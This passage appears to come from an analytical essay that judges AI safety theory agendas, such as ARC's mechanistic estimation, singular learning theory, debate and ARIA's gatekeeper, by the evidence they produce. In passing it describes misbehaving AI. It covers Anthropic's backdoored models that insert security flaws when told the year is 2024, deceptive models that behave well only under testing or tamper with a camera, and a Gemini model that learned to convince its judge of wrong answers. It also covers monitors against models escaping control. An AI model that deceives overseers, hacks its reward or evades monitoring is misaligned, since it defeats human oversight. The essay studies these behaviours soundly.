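Accuracy on those hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy questions, where length and formatting favour the right answer. This drop is expected if a model relies less on style. Overall accuracy barely changed. The best published result from a rival method, SteerRM, was a gain of 13.2 points, but on a different reward model. Giving less weight to examples that reward length did far worse. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked on a model from another family.

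Nanda's team said it would be delighted by a complex but verifiably useful method, and this result is the closest singular learning theory has come to one. It is weaker as a test of the theory. The researchers used the same benchmark to set the target and score the result, and they found the best target and strength by trying several. The theory describes the effect of very small changes to the weights, but theirs were large enough to reverse the labels of about 5% of the examples. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, which they had also consulted while choosing the target.

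As a side effect, the new reward model had become much worse at recognising good answers to sensitive questions that a chatbot ought to answer. The researchers suspected a small class of training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and they confirmed by experiment that these examples were largely responsible. This was a better test because the method produced a specific claim about the cause of a failure, and the claim could have been wrong.

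### A test by outsiders

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a kind of check that supporters of a research agenda seldom run on it. Ji, Wang and Sun, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters closes nested brackets. By disabling its components one at a time and in groups, they identified 26 of the 144 as the circuit for this task. They then tested whether the geometry of the loss identified the same components.

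At the end of training, a component's estimated learning coefficient partly tracked the effect of disabling it. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the components identically. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, although the researchers hadn't worked out the circuit for that case.

The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions and took the samples outside the neighbourhood that the theory describes. Ji and colleagues therefore kept the samples close to the trained weights. The estimate then depended almost entirely on ordinary curvature, which statisticians have long measured, and the correction for everything else was typically about 0.03%. Changes in a component's curvature during training correlated with changes in its importance at 0.51. But much of this came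 from a trend across the whole model, since comparing a component's curvature with the *typical* change in importance gave 0.50. A simpler measure, the curvature when one scales a component's output slightly up or down, had a correlation of 0.97.

Murfet's team at Timaeus reported that its 2024 papers verified key predictions of the theory and scaled its techniques to billions of parameters. The UCLA results suggest that a technique can work at a larger scale even if the theory's explanation of it does not hold there. These results cover only one model and one artificial task, and one of them favours the wandering sampler, which tracked the model's growing ability to locate the last unclosed bracket when none of the local measures did. Even so, a reviewer should ask whether plain curvature would have done as well for any result in this area. For the reward model, a comparison with influence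 functions, an older way to estimate the effect of a training example, would test the theory more directly than the comparison with SteerRM.

### Averages and rare failures

The successes mostly concern averages and other summary numbers. Sharpness is one number for a whole network, and µP is used to find the learning rate that gives the lowest average loss. Simon and colleagues deliberately choose this focus because they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case guarantees. The failure of the classical guarantees suggests that this is sensible. Even the averages aren't fully understood. A model's loss follows a power law in its size, data and compute, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponent beforehand.

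The failures people fear are rare and specific. AISI gives the example of a model that does well on its training loss but acts unsafely when the inputs change or when someone supplies a worst-case prompt. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million responses, and each failure adds 10 to the loss for that response. The average loss rises by 0.00001. If the average is about 2, a theory that predicts it to within 1% can be off by 0.02, or 2,000 times that rise, so its predictions would not reveal the failures.

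The reward model is a real example. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but its accuracy on the easy versions of the sensitive questions that a chatbot should answer fell by 44 points. Even a perfect prediction of overall accuracy would not have revealed the 44-point drop.

To close the gap, theorists would have to predict how often a particular model will do a particular harmful thing on a stated kind of input, calculating the rate from the weights or the training data before anyone has seen the model do it. The rate should be low enough for ordinary testing to miss but high enough to check. If the prediction is one in a million, ten million trials should produce about ten failures, which is easy to tell apart from one or a hundred. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple extrapolation from smaller tests. Several such successes would be some reason to trust the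 same calculation at one in a billion, where checking is impractical.

The equivalent for singular learning theory would be to correctly predict when in training a dangerous behaviour will appear, in a model that nobody had used to tune the method.

A few people have worked on parts of this. ARC has tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. In 2025 Erik Jones and others at Anthropic tested models on a modest number of prompts and used the results to forecast how bad the worst responses would be over up to a thousand times as many. They extrapolated from the models' outputs and needed no theory of how the models had learned, so their method is a good baseline for a theory to beat. Resolution lists estimating low probabilities among its areas of interest. It also hopes to prove that, under some assumptions about the training process, some training methods make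 unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training, but it doesn't aim to prove this for neural networks.

All these forecasts depend on knowing what inputs the model will receive. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of escaping human control might never fail on any input the testers can think of. For such a model, theorists would have to predict which conditions trigger the misbehaviour as well as how often it occurs, and that requires knowing something about the model's goals. Simon and colleagues don't include predicting rare failures among the ten open problems they expect a theory of learning to solve in the next decade.

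## Which intermediate results show that an agenda is advancing

A theory that predicts rare failures may be many years away, so funders have to judge an agenda by smaller results. A smaller result is informative only if it is more likely to come from an agenda that will eventually succeed than from one that will fail.

Bayes' rule shows how far such a result should move a funder:

new odds of success = old odds × (chance of the result if the agenda will succeed ÷ chance of the result if it will fail)

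Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. A result has a 90% chance of appearing if the agenda will succeed and a 30% chance if it will fail. The result is three times as likely if the agenda will succeed, so observing it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of success. If the result had an 80% chance of appearing even if the agenda will fail, observing it would raise the chance of success only to 11%.

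Failing to get a result would also change the chance of success, lowering it from 10% to 1.6% in the first example and to about 5% in the second. Missing a result that everyone expects is therefore a good reason to worry, even though getting it would be little reason to celebrate.

### Estimating without sampling

ARC's agenda is a good one to test in this way, because since 2025 it has had a goal that outsiders can partly check. Its matching sampling principle holds that, given the same computing power, an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything about the network at least as well as random sampling can.

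The idea is easiest to see in a single unit of a network. Suppose its input *x* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and its output is max(0, *x*), so it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Calculus gives the average output exactly:

σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

Someone who didn't know the formula could estimate the average output by drawing random inputs and averaging the results. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.584σ, so the standard error after *N* draws is 0.584σ/√*N*. Reducing it to 1% of the average takes about 21,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 2.1 million, while the formula takes the same amount of computation at any precision.

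Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The catastrophe has a chance of one in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

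The full principle lets the algorithm read an "explanation" of the network, which can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. In ARC's first version, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, and nothing known about its structure explains why. A sampler would estimate that the average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an average of zero would adjust only for those hundred inputs, so its estimate would hardly move. The method is meant to be this cautious because a deceptive model might behave well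 on every input the testers try. But without a formal definition, whether an estimator passes depends partly on ARC's own judgement.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

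The formula for a single unit is exact in the first layer because each unit there receives a weighted sum of normal inputs. Units in the second layer receive numbers that are never negative and depend on the same original inputs, so their sums are only approximately normal. The researchers correct for this with *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances and extends to three-way and higher relationships. For a normal distribution, all cumulants after the covariances are zero. The algorithm carries cumulants up to order *K* from layer to layer and ignores the rest. In a network of width *n*, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth.

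Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used the more common max(0, *x*). At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. The theory also correctly predicted that without two technical adjustments, the error would stop shrinking as networks got wider.

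The experiment most relevant to safety estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,700 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost never have produced the event. This is close to the forecast of rare failures that learning theory lacks, but the networks were untrained.

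That exception limits what a funder can conclude. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the agenda to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and training is the inductive step. He expects the inductive step to be much harder. If ARC fails, it will probably be because nobody can find and use the structure that training creates, in which case the result on random networks would have appeared anyway. Suppose the result had a 90% chance of appearing if ARC will succeed and a 60% chance if ARC will fail. Seeing the result should then raise a funder's estimate of ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 14%.

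ARC has similar results for random logical formulas, random matrices and a problem in high-dimensional geometry. All four results concern objects without learned structure, and if a doomed agenda could produce one of them, it could probably produce the others. The right figure is therefore much closer to 14% than to the 36% we would get by treating the results as independent, each with the same ratio.

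### Networks that have learned something

The next harder case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. The method for random networks ignores higher cumulants, so it may fail here, because training can make those the largest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an alternative, which is to write the network as a polynomial, store the coefficients in the explanation, and calculate the average from an infinite series. In 2025, ARC could store the coefficients but could sum the series efficiently only if the hidden layer was enormous.

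*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal view, acknowledges that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to point out structure. It also explains why the finished weights may not be enough to reveal a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it. A fair test on trained networks should therefore give ARC's algorithm the record of training as well as the finished weights.

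Very small networks have also proved hard to understand. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to do the same for a 432-parameter model despite substantial effort, and a trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times that size.

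These failures count against ARC's second bet, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the network. Training a model with 432 parameters takes very little computing power, but several researchers failed to explain it. This evidence is weaker because people were doing the explaining, and ARC wants an algorithm to do it during training. The explanation may be as unreadable as the weights themselves, since ARC doesn't need anyone to understand the model. ARC doesn't have such an algorithm yet, but one that worked on the 432-parameter model would be a far better sign than another result on random networks.

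Researchers have done almost no work on two further steps. The first is to extend the estimators from input distributions that can be written down to the inputs users send a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down. The second is to apply the method to a frontier model, since no part of it has been tried on one.

### A contest open to anyone

ARC also invited outsiders to beat its own methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights, using a fixed amount of arithmetic. The contest platform AIcrowd ran the competition, and entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC hoped that the best entries would avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd said this would depend on the results.

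The warm-up networks were 256 units wide and eight layers deep, about where ARC's methods had started to lose. For the first main phase, the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Each layer adds to the errors of the one before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (depth ÷ width)ᴷ. With *K* = 3, going from 8 layers to 32 would raise this limit 64-fold.

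AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling. Several of the strongest entries replaced random inputs with a set spread as evenly as possible over all directions, and used less computation on units that were nearly always on or nearly always off.

One team also tested how far ARC's approach could go by taking an estimator that tracks only means and covariances and replacing its approximate values with the true ones at every layer. Even this version would have finished about fifth on the leaderboard at the time, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of the entries compiled with help from a language model. This negative result is unusually informative because it limits every existing or future method that works by estimating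 those two statistics better.

Another team made progress on the approach by keeping a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants instead of calculating them in full. This cut the error at the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method, and beat the full fourth-order method with roughly 1/200 of the computation. The error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread sampling.

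The contest doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle only requires an algorithm to match plain random sampling, and a contest can't show that no better algorithm exists. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry found that the two approaches performed almost equally well at the exact dimensions used in the first phase, and that analytic methods did better in wider or shallower networks. Wu and colleagues also conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic estimator can match *any* method of estimation, and the clever samplers are a harder test of that conjecture.

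The organisers then made the networks for the second phase 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, specifically to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. There is a reasonable case for the change, because large language models are also wide for their depth. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1/128. But choosing networks that suit cumulant methods makes those methods more likely to win whether or not the agenda will succeed, so a win in the second phase should raise a funder's confidence less than a win in the first would have. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due on 15 November.

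The contest is also a good source of evidence because every entrant's computation went through the same meter and the final ranking used networks that entrants hadn't seen. These precautions were necessary, since the organisers removed two leading entries from the first phase whose scores no published technique could explain, and another entrant reported a flaw in the meter and disowned the score it had produced.

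### A conjecture that turned out to be false

In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a bolder belief, that mechanistic estimates always improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method. ARC had a similar, precise conjecture about the sum of squared errors as computation grows. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*m* after *m* samples, so its sum over all *m* is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does well enough to make the equivalent sum finite, which amounts to a modest, logarithmic speedup.

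*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this holds in several cases, such as random logical formulas, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof while working with ARC.

The counterexample does little direct damage to ARC's plan, because the original principle requires only a tie with sampling, and ARC expects its large gains to come from the structure of trained networks. The episode is better evidence about how ARC works. ARC stated a belief precisely enough for someone to refute it, then published the refutation. It also published the models it had failed to explain. When a team reports only its successes, observers can't tell how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

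### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025 over his doubts, compared the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and no analysis of the weights will uncover a deeper reason. An explanation has to accept some facts like this as given. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as given, it will miss the deception it was supposed to find. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which facts to accept.

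He also doubted that ARC could direct its effort to the right questions. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might use all its compute rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the model's plans to deceive people. A related problem is that explanations of what agents do often refer to their goals. "The AI wants to protect the diamond, and it is competent" explains why a security camera shows a diamond, but this explanation fits an AI that has tampered with the camera just as well.

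All this depends on ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reasonably short explanation. Matolcsi doubted this. One difficult case was the Hadamard conjecture, under which certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Most mathematicians expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC had found a simple argument for it.

An ARC researcher, giving a personal view, first replied that a general framework for explaining networks would probably be useful for something even if the detailed plans failed. They later conceded that any realistic use would have to handle facts learned from data, and that ARC should start on this problem sooner.

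In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer. It now expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing as many games as the same amount of computation allows. Only facts about the outside world can go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest set of them. "Obama follows Barack" qualifies because it is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model, but "the model always behaves well" doesn't, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also thinks it no longer has to choose which questions deserve an explanation, because a single explanation should cover the model's whole learned structure, with unimportant details left to the estimator's extra computing time.

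This position is much clearer, and it settles where to draw the line, at least in principle. As ARC admits, it does so largely by making the earlier steps harder. If ARC has to explain everything, then being unable to explain a model with 432 parameters is a visible failure, whereas under the older version ARC could have attributed it to brute facts. This makes ARC's agenda easier to judge, though not necessarily more likely to succeed.

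Matolcsi also said in advance what would change his mind. If ARC used one method to explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, he would be extremely impressed and start to hope that the method might work in realistic cases. If ARC explained networks for only one task, he would want to see the details first. Few critics offer a test this specific, and funders should want one from every critic they consult.

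Even so, the two sides might disagree after the test, because they start so far apart. Suppose Matolcsi's "roughly zero" chance of success means one in a thousand, and that the result he described is 30 times likelier if ARC will succeed than if it will fail. Someone who started at 10%, the low end of the range ARC's staff usually give, would move to 77%, while Matolcsi would move to about 3%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence. A funder who hasn't chosen between their starting points would still learn a great deal from the result.

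### An admired theorem in agent foundations

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is probably the most admired result in agent foundations. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would already know whether a distant digit of π is a 7. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need sensible probabilities for claims they haven't yet proved or disproved.

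The theory treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. The reasoner sets the price of every share each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell these shares and pay out on only about one in ten, making an average profit of 40 cents per share. To avoid endless losses, the reasoner has to lower the price towards 10 cents.

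A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices don't allow any efficiently computable trader to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists by describing an algorithm that simulates more and more traders and each day finds prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

The result impressed people because one condition implied so many properties. The prices converge over time, and their limits obey the laws of probability. The reasoner learns to recognise patterns among theorems before the slow process has proved them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and comes to trust its future judgement, and it avoids the paradoxes that self-reference usually causes.

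None of this made the safety benefits much clearer. The guarantees apply in the long run, with no bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Above all, MIRI was nearly as likely to prove the theorem if agent foundations would never make an AI system safer as if it would. The proof depended on whether the problem had a solution and whether MIRI's researchers were good enough to find it. If the chance of a proof were 50% given that the agenda would eventually help and 40% given that it wouldn't, the theorem would raise the estimated probability that the agenda will help from 10% to about 12%.

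Logical induction was much stronger evidence for a different claim, that MIRI could solve hard problems of its own choosing. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted this after reading earlier papers, so it was reasonable for the funder to think better of the team. But the advisers had also doubted that solving such problems would matter, and the result gave them little reason to change their minds about that. A funder needs to estimate a team's ability separately from the value of solving its problems, because otherwise an impressive theorem will raise both estimates.

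A milestone for the second estimate would have needed to involve a system other than the idealised one. For instance, MIRI could have used the theory to predict which errors in a language model's probabilities for mathematical claims would disappear as the model improved, and which would persist. If the prediction had failed, the theorem would still have been true, but a funder would have learned something about its usefulness.

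### When a funder should stop

A good milestone tests the step that is most likely to fail. For ARC, that step is handling structure learned in training, and for much of agent foundations it is connecting the work to any real system. Researchers sensibly start with the easier steps, so early successes are weak evidence that the whole agenda will work.

ARC and a funder could agree on a suitable test now. An outsider would train twenty small networks on different tasks and plant a failure in a few of them that occurs once in ten million inputs. ARC would supply a single program, with no adjustments for individual networks, that reads the training record and estimates each network's average output and failure rate. Having planted the failures, the outsider would know their true rates, and would compare the program's estimates with those from sampling and simple extrapolation using the same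 amount of compute. If the program had an 80% chance of passing by the deadline in an agenda that will succeed and a 10% chance in one that will fail, passing would raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to 47%, and failing would cut it to 2.4%.

The funder should base the deadline on how fast the researchers expect to progress. Christiano thinks it could become clear within 6 to 12 months that a bet is failing, so a funder could reasonably give ARC until the end of 2027, which allows for some optimism in his estimate. If ARC still can't handle any network that has learned something by then, the funder should stop paying for the ambitious plan, unless ARC can point to an obstacle it has since removed. The funder shouldn't grant a second extension on the same grounds, because the milestone would then have little effect on funding.

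Some results should end the funding sooner. One is a counterexample to the matching sampling principle that covers the kind of networks training produces, not just specially constructed ones. Another is evidence that the compute needed to explain a network grows much faster than the compute needed to train it. If it grows with the square, for example, a network that takes 1,000 times as much compute to train would take a million times as much to explain, so a method that needs little compute on small networks would be useless on large ones. A funder could see this trend in models with a few thousand parameters, long before anyone tried the method on a frontier model.

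When a team changes its goal, a funder should still record the old goal as unmet, even if the new one is better. Otherwise, a team that replaces its goals often enough will never be recorded as missing one. ARC, for example, once hoped to create a formal language for all informal mathematical arguments, but later gave that lower priority than beating sampling. The change was probably an improvement, because the new goal is easier to check.

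For agent foundations, a funder may be unable to agree on a test that the agenda could fail before the grant ends. It can still support the work as mathematics, or as a cheap way to keep a few capable people thinking about a neglected problem. It should then fix the budget in advance and not raise it because of theorems that would have appeared anyway.

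## How a theoretical result would come to be used

A research agenda can reach every milestone without improving safety, because somebody outside it has to act on the results. They could do so in at least five ways. One is to use a theorem in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

| Form of use | Who adopts it | What it costs them | What would persuade them |
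|---|---|---|---|
| Change to training | The team that trains a developer's models | Computing power, delay, perhaps a weaker model | A gain on their own models at nearly full size |
| Measurement or monitor | A developer's safety team, or an outside evaluator | Access to the model, time spent on false alarms | It catches failures that cheaper checks miss |
| Argument in a safety case | The developer, and whoever reviews the case | A later release, or none if the argument fails | The theorem's assumptions hold for the actual model |
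| Proof or obstacle that warns | Company leaders and governments | Dropping a plan or slowing down | The obstacle affects real systems as well as idealised ones |
| Clearer concepts | Other researchers | Their time | The concepts suggest experiments nobody had thought of |

### How far each kind of use has got

The clearest case of theory changing how developers train models is maximal update parametrisation (µP), which saves money by letting them reuse a small model's settings on a large one. A safety method is more likely to cost money. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the training methods that work for alignment may be slower than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 10. A three-month training run would then take six months to two and a half years. Irving thinks developers might accept this during a temporary pause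 but would struggle to do so in a race, so better evidence alone might not get such a method adopted.

A monitor is cheaper, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose one response in a million is dangerous and a monitor wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand. Staff must then review about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Developers use some monitors anyway. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that no developer had protections against a model escaping human control when AISI began its research on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. But researchers developed such defences by simulating and attacking them, with little help from deep theory. The local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's main measurement, has apparently been used only in research experiments.

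Theorems could matter more in safety cases, which have to cover situations nobody has tested. AISI set up a safety case team soon after Irving arrived in 2024. The next year its researchers sketched a case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer trains the system through debate between AI systems, and the case depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate a few errors. Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The sketch identifies problems that researchers would have to solve first, so no developer could rely on it yet.

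*How theory can help AI safety* offers chaos theory as a model for proofs that serve as warnings. Combining its theorems with observations of the atmosphere lets forecasters calculate how fast their errors grow, which gives them a strong reason not to try to predict next month's weather. Dovetail would like a comparable result about how badly things go when a powerful agent pursues slightly wrong goals, but says that no theorem yet supports what people believe about this. Governments do listen to technical findings. Irving helped with the wording of the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model received wide attention in several governments. But these were advice and test results, whereas a minister who reads a theorem also has to decide whether its assumptions describe the real world.

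The last row of the table is the best evidence that agent foundations has had influence. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Scott Garrabrant and Joar Skalse, described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals. In 2024 Hubinger's team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. So an idea from reasoning about hypothetical systems affected what a leading developer tested, although it helped that Hubinger had gone to work there.

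### Debate, from a theorem to a training run

Debate has the longest record of any theoretical idea about how to train safe AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, when all three were at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone, and training rewards the system that convinces the judge.

The proposal drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time and one adviser can check a solved sudoku but can't check a claim that White wins a board game with best play. If Black has ten possible replies at each of six turns, White's adviser has to cover a million lines of play. With an opposing adviser, the judge needs to see only one line, because the opponent picks the replies most likely to refute the claim. The 2018 paper proved that perfect debaters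 can settle a very large class of problems in this way. In the paper's first experiment, a simple image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. At OpenAI, Irving then hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The team found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, then got stuck on one. The dishonest debater would give a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake, but neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Barnes published this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020. It affects any method in which AI systems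 explain their answers to a weaker judge. It is a good example of an obstacle that serves as a warning, though experimenters found it before theorists modelled it.

Theorists have since looked for ways around it. Protocols from 2024 handled debaters with realistic computing power, but only for a limited class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extended this to problems that can be broken into parts so that a few small errors in the parts don't overturn the answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same problems.

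In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob has no idea which ones are wrong, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a mistake about one paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50. Under the new rule, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

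The debate then repeats on the part Bob picked, until the question is simple enough for a person to judge. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, he catches a lie about once in 1,024 debates, so running around 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking all 99 parts at every level would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which the 2025 protocol did not guarantee. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions, so theorists will have to assume something about how people judge to make more progress.

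The protocol assumes that the human answers at the bottom are correct. It also rules out any long argument in which every step is essential, because one error would invalidate it. Alice would have to find several independent lines of support, which may not exist for some true claims.

Experiments with AI debaters have been slower to show a benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate in a 2022 study, and that a later study found debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. Neither study trained a capable model to debate.

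Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When no critic argued against its solutions, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who can't check the answers also can't tell when to stop training.

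The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long criticisms. In early trials it wrote longer and longer ones, and soon won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players.

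The experiment tests the 2018 idea much more than the later theorems. Its debates usually consisted of one solution and one criticism, with no division into parts and no penalty for fragile arguments. Irving says that current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of argument, so they may not yet be able to follow the newer protocols. The theorists and the experimenters do have some contact, since Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on both 2026 papers.

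Irving believes the leading developers all plan to use some form of AI supervision of AI. Debate is only one form, and no developer is publicly known to train a released model with it as a safety measure. The closest example of large-scale use that Li and colleagues cite is from 2025, when researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Their purpose was to make the model better at mathematics, and the method's resemblance to debate doesn't show that the theory influenced them.

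### Has any theory nonprofit changed frontier training?

Resolution's founders, who include the people who built Timaeus and are well placed to know, say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They call the difficulty of doing so within two or three years "immense".

The possible counterexamples mostly support them. µP affected large-scale training, but it came from researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, is now the main alignment technique. Christiano and Irving helped establish it while working for AI developers, and it also made chatbots far more useful. The concept of deceptive alignment changed what Anthropic tested, but not its standard training method.

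In both successful cases, the method made models cheaper or better to use, and its inventors had colleagues who trained large models. A nonprofit with a costly safety method has neither advantage. Irving once thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but he now calls this "a bad take" because companies consider too narrow a range of strategies. So far, the ideas that changed training have come from inside companies, though he may be right that new ideas are more likely to come from outside them.

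Resolution plans to show developers an obstacle and two algorithms, one that fails because of the obstacle and one that doesn't, and to support the comparison with proofs and small experiments. Developers would then have to reproduce the result on their own systems and tune it. Irving expects some resistance, because developers have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He says they used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't. Resolution also expects that it may need strong security before developers will let it use their best models.

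### ARIA's attempt to plan for use

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to solve the adoption problem in advance. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" (Dalrymple, 2024, *Safeguarded AI*). People and AI systems would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as harm. An AI controller could run the grid only if it came with a proof that a simple program could check, showing that the probability of harm was below an agreed limit.

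The plan had three parts, each meant to refute a different kind of sceptic. The first would build the language for models and proofs, to refute people who thought nobody could specify safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that came with such proofs and still outperformed ordinary ones. The third was meant to end with an organisation running one of these systems in production, to refute people who thought nobody would use them even if they worked. After early feedback, ARIA issued its call for applications earlier than planned so that future users could influence the requirements.

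Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives of everyone building powerful AI. If they believed that the gatekeeper approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and would yield more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime, agreeing to it might be rational for all of them.

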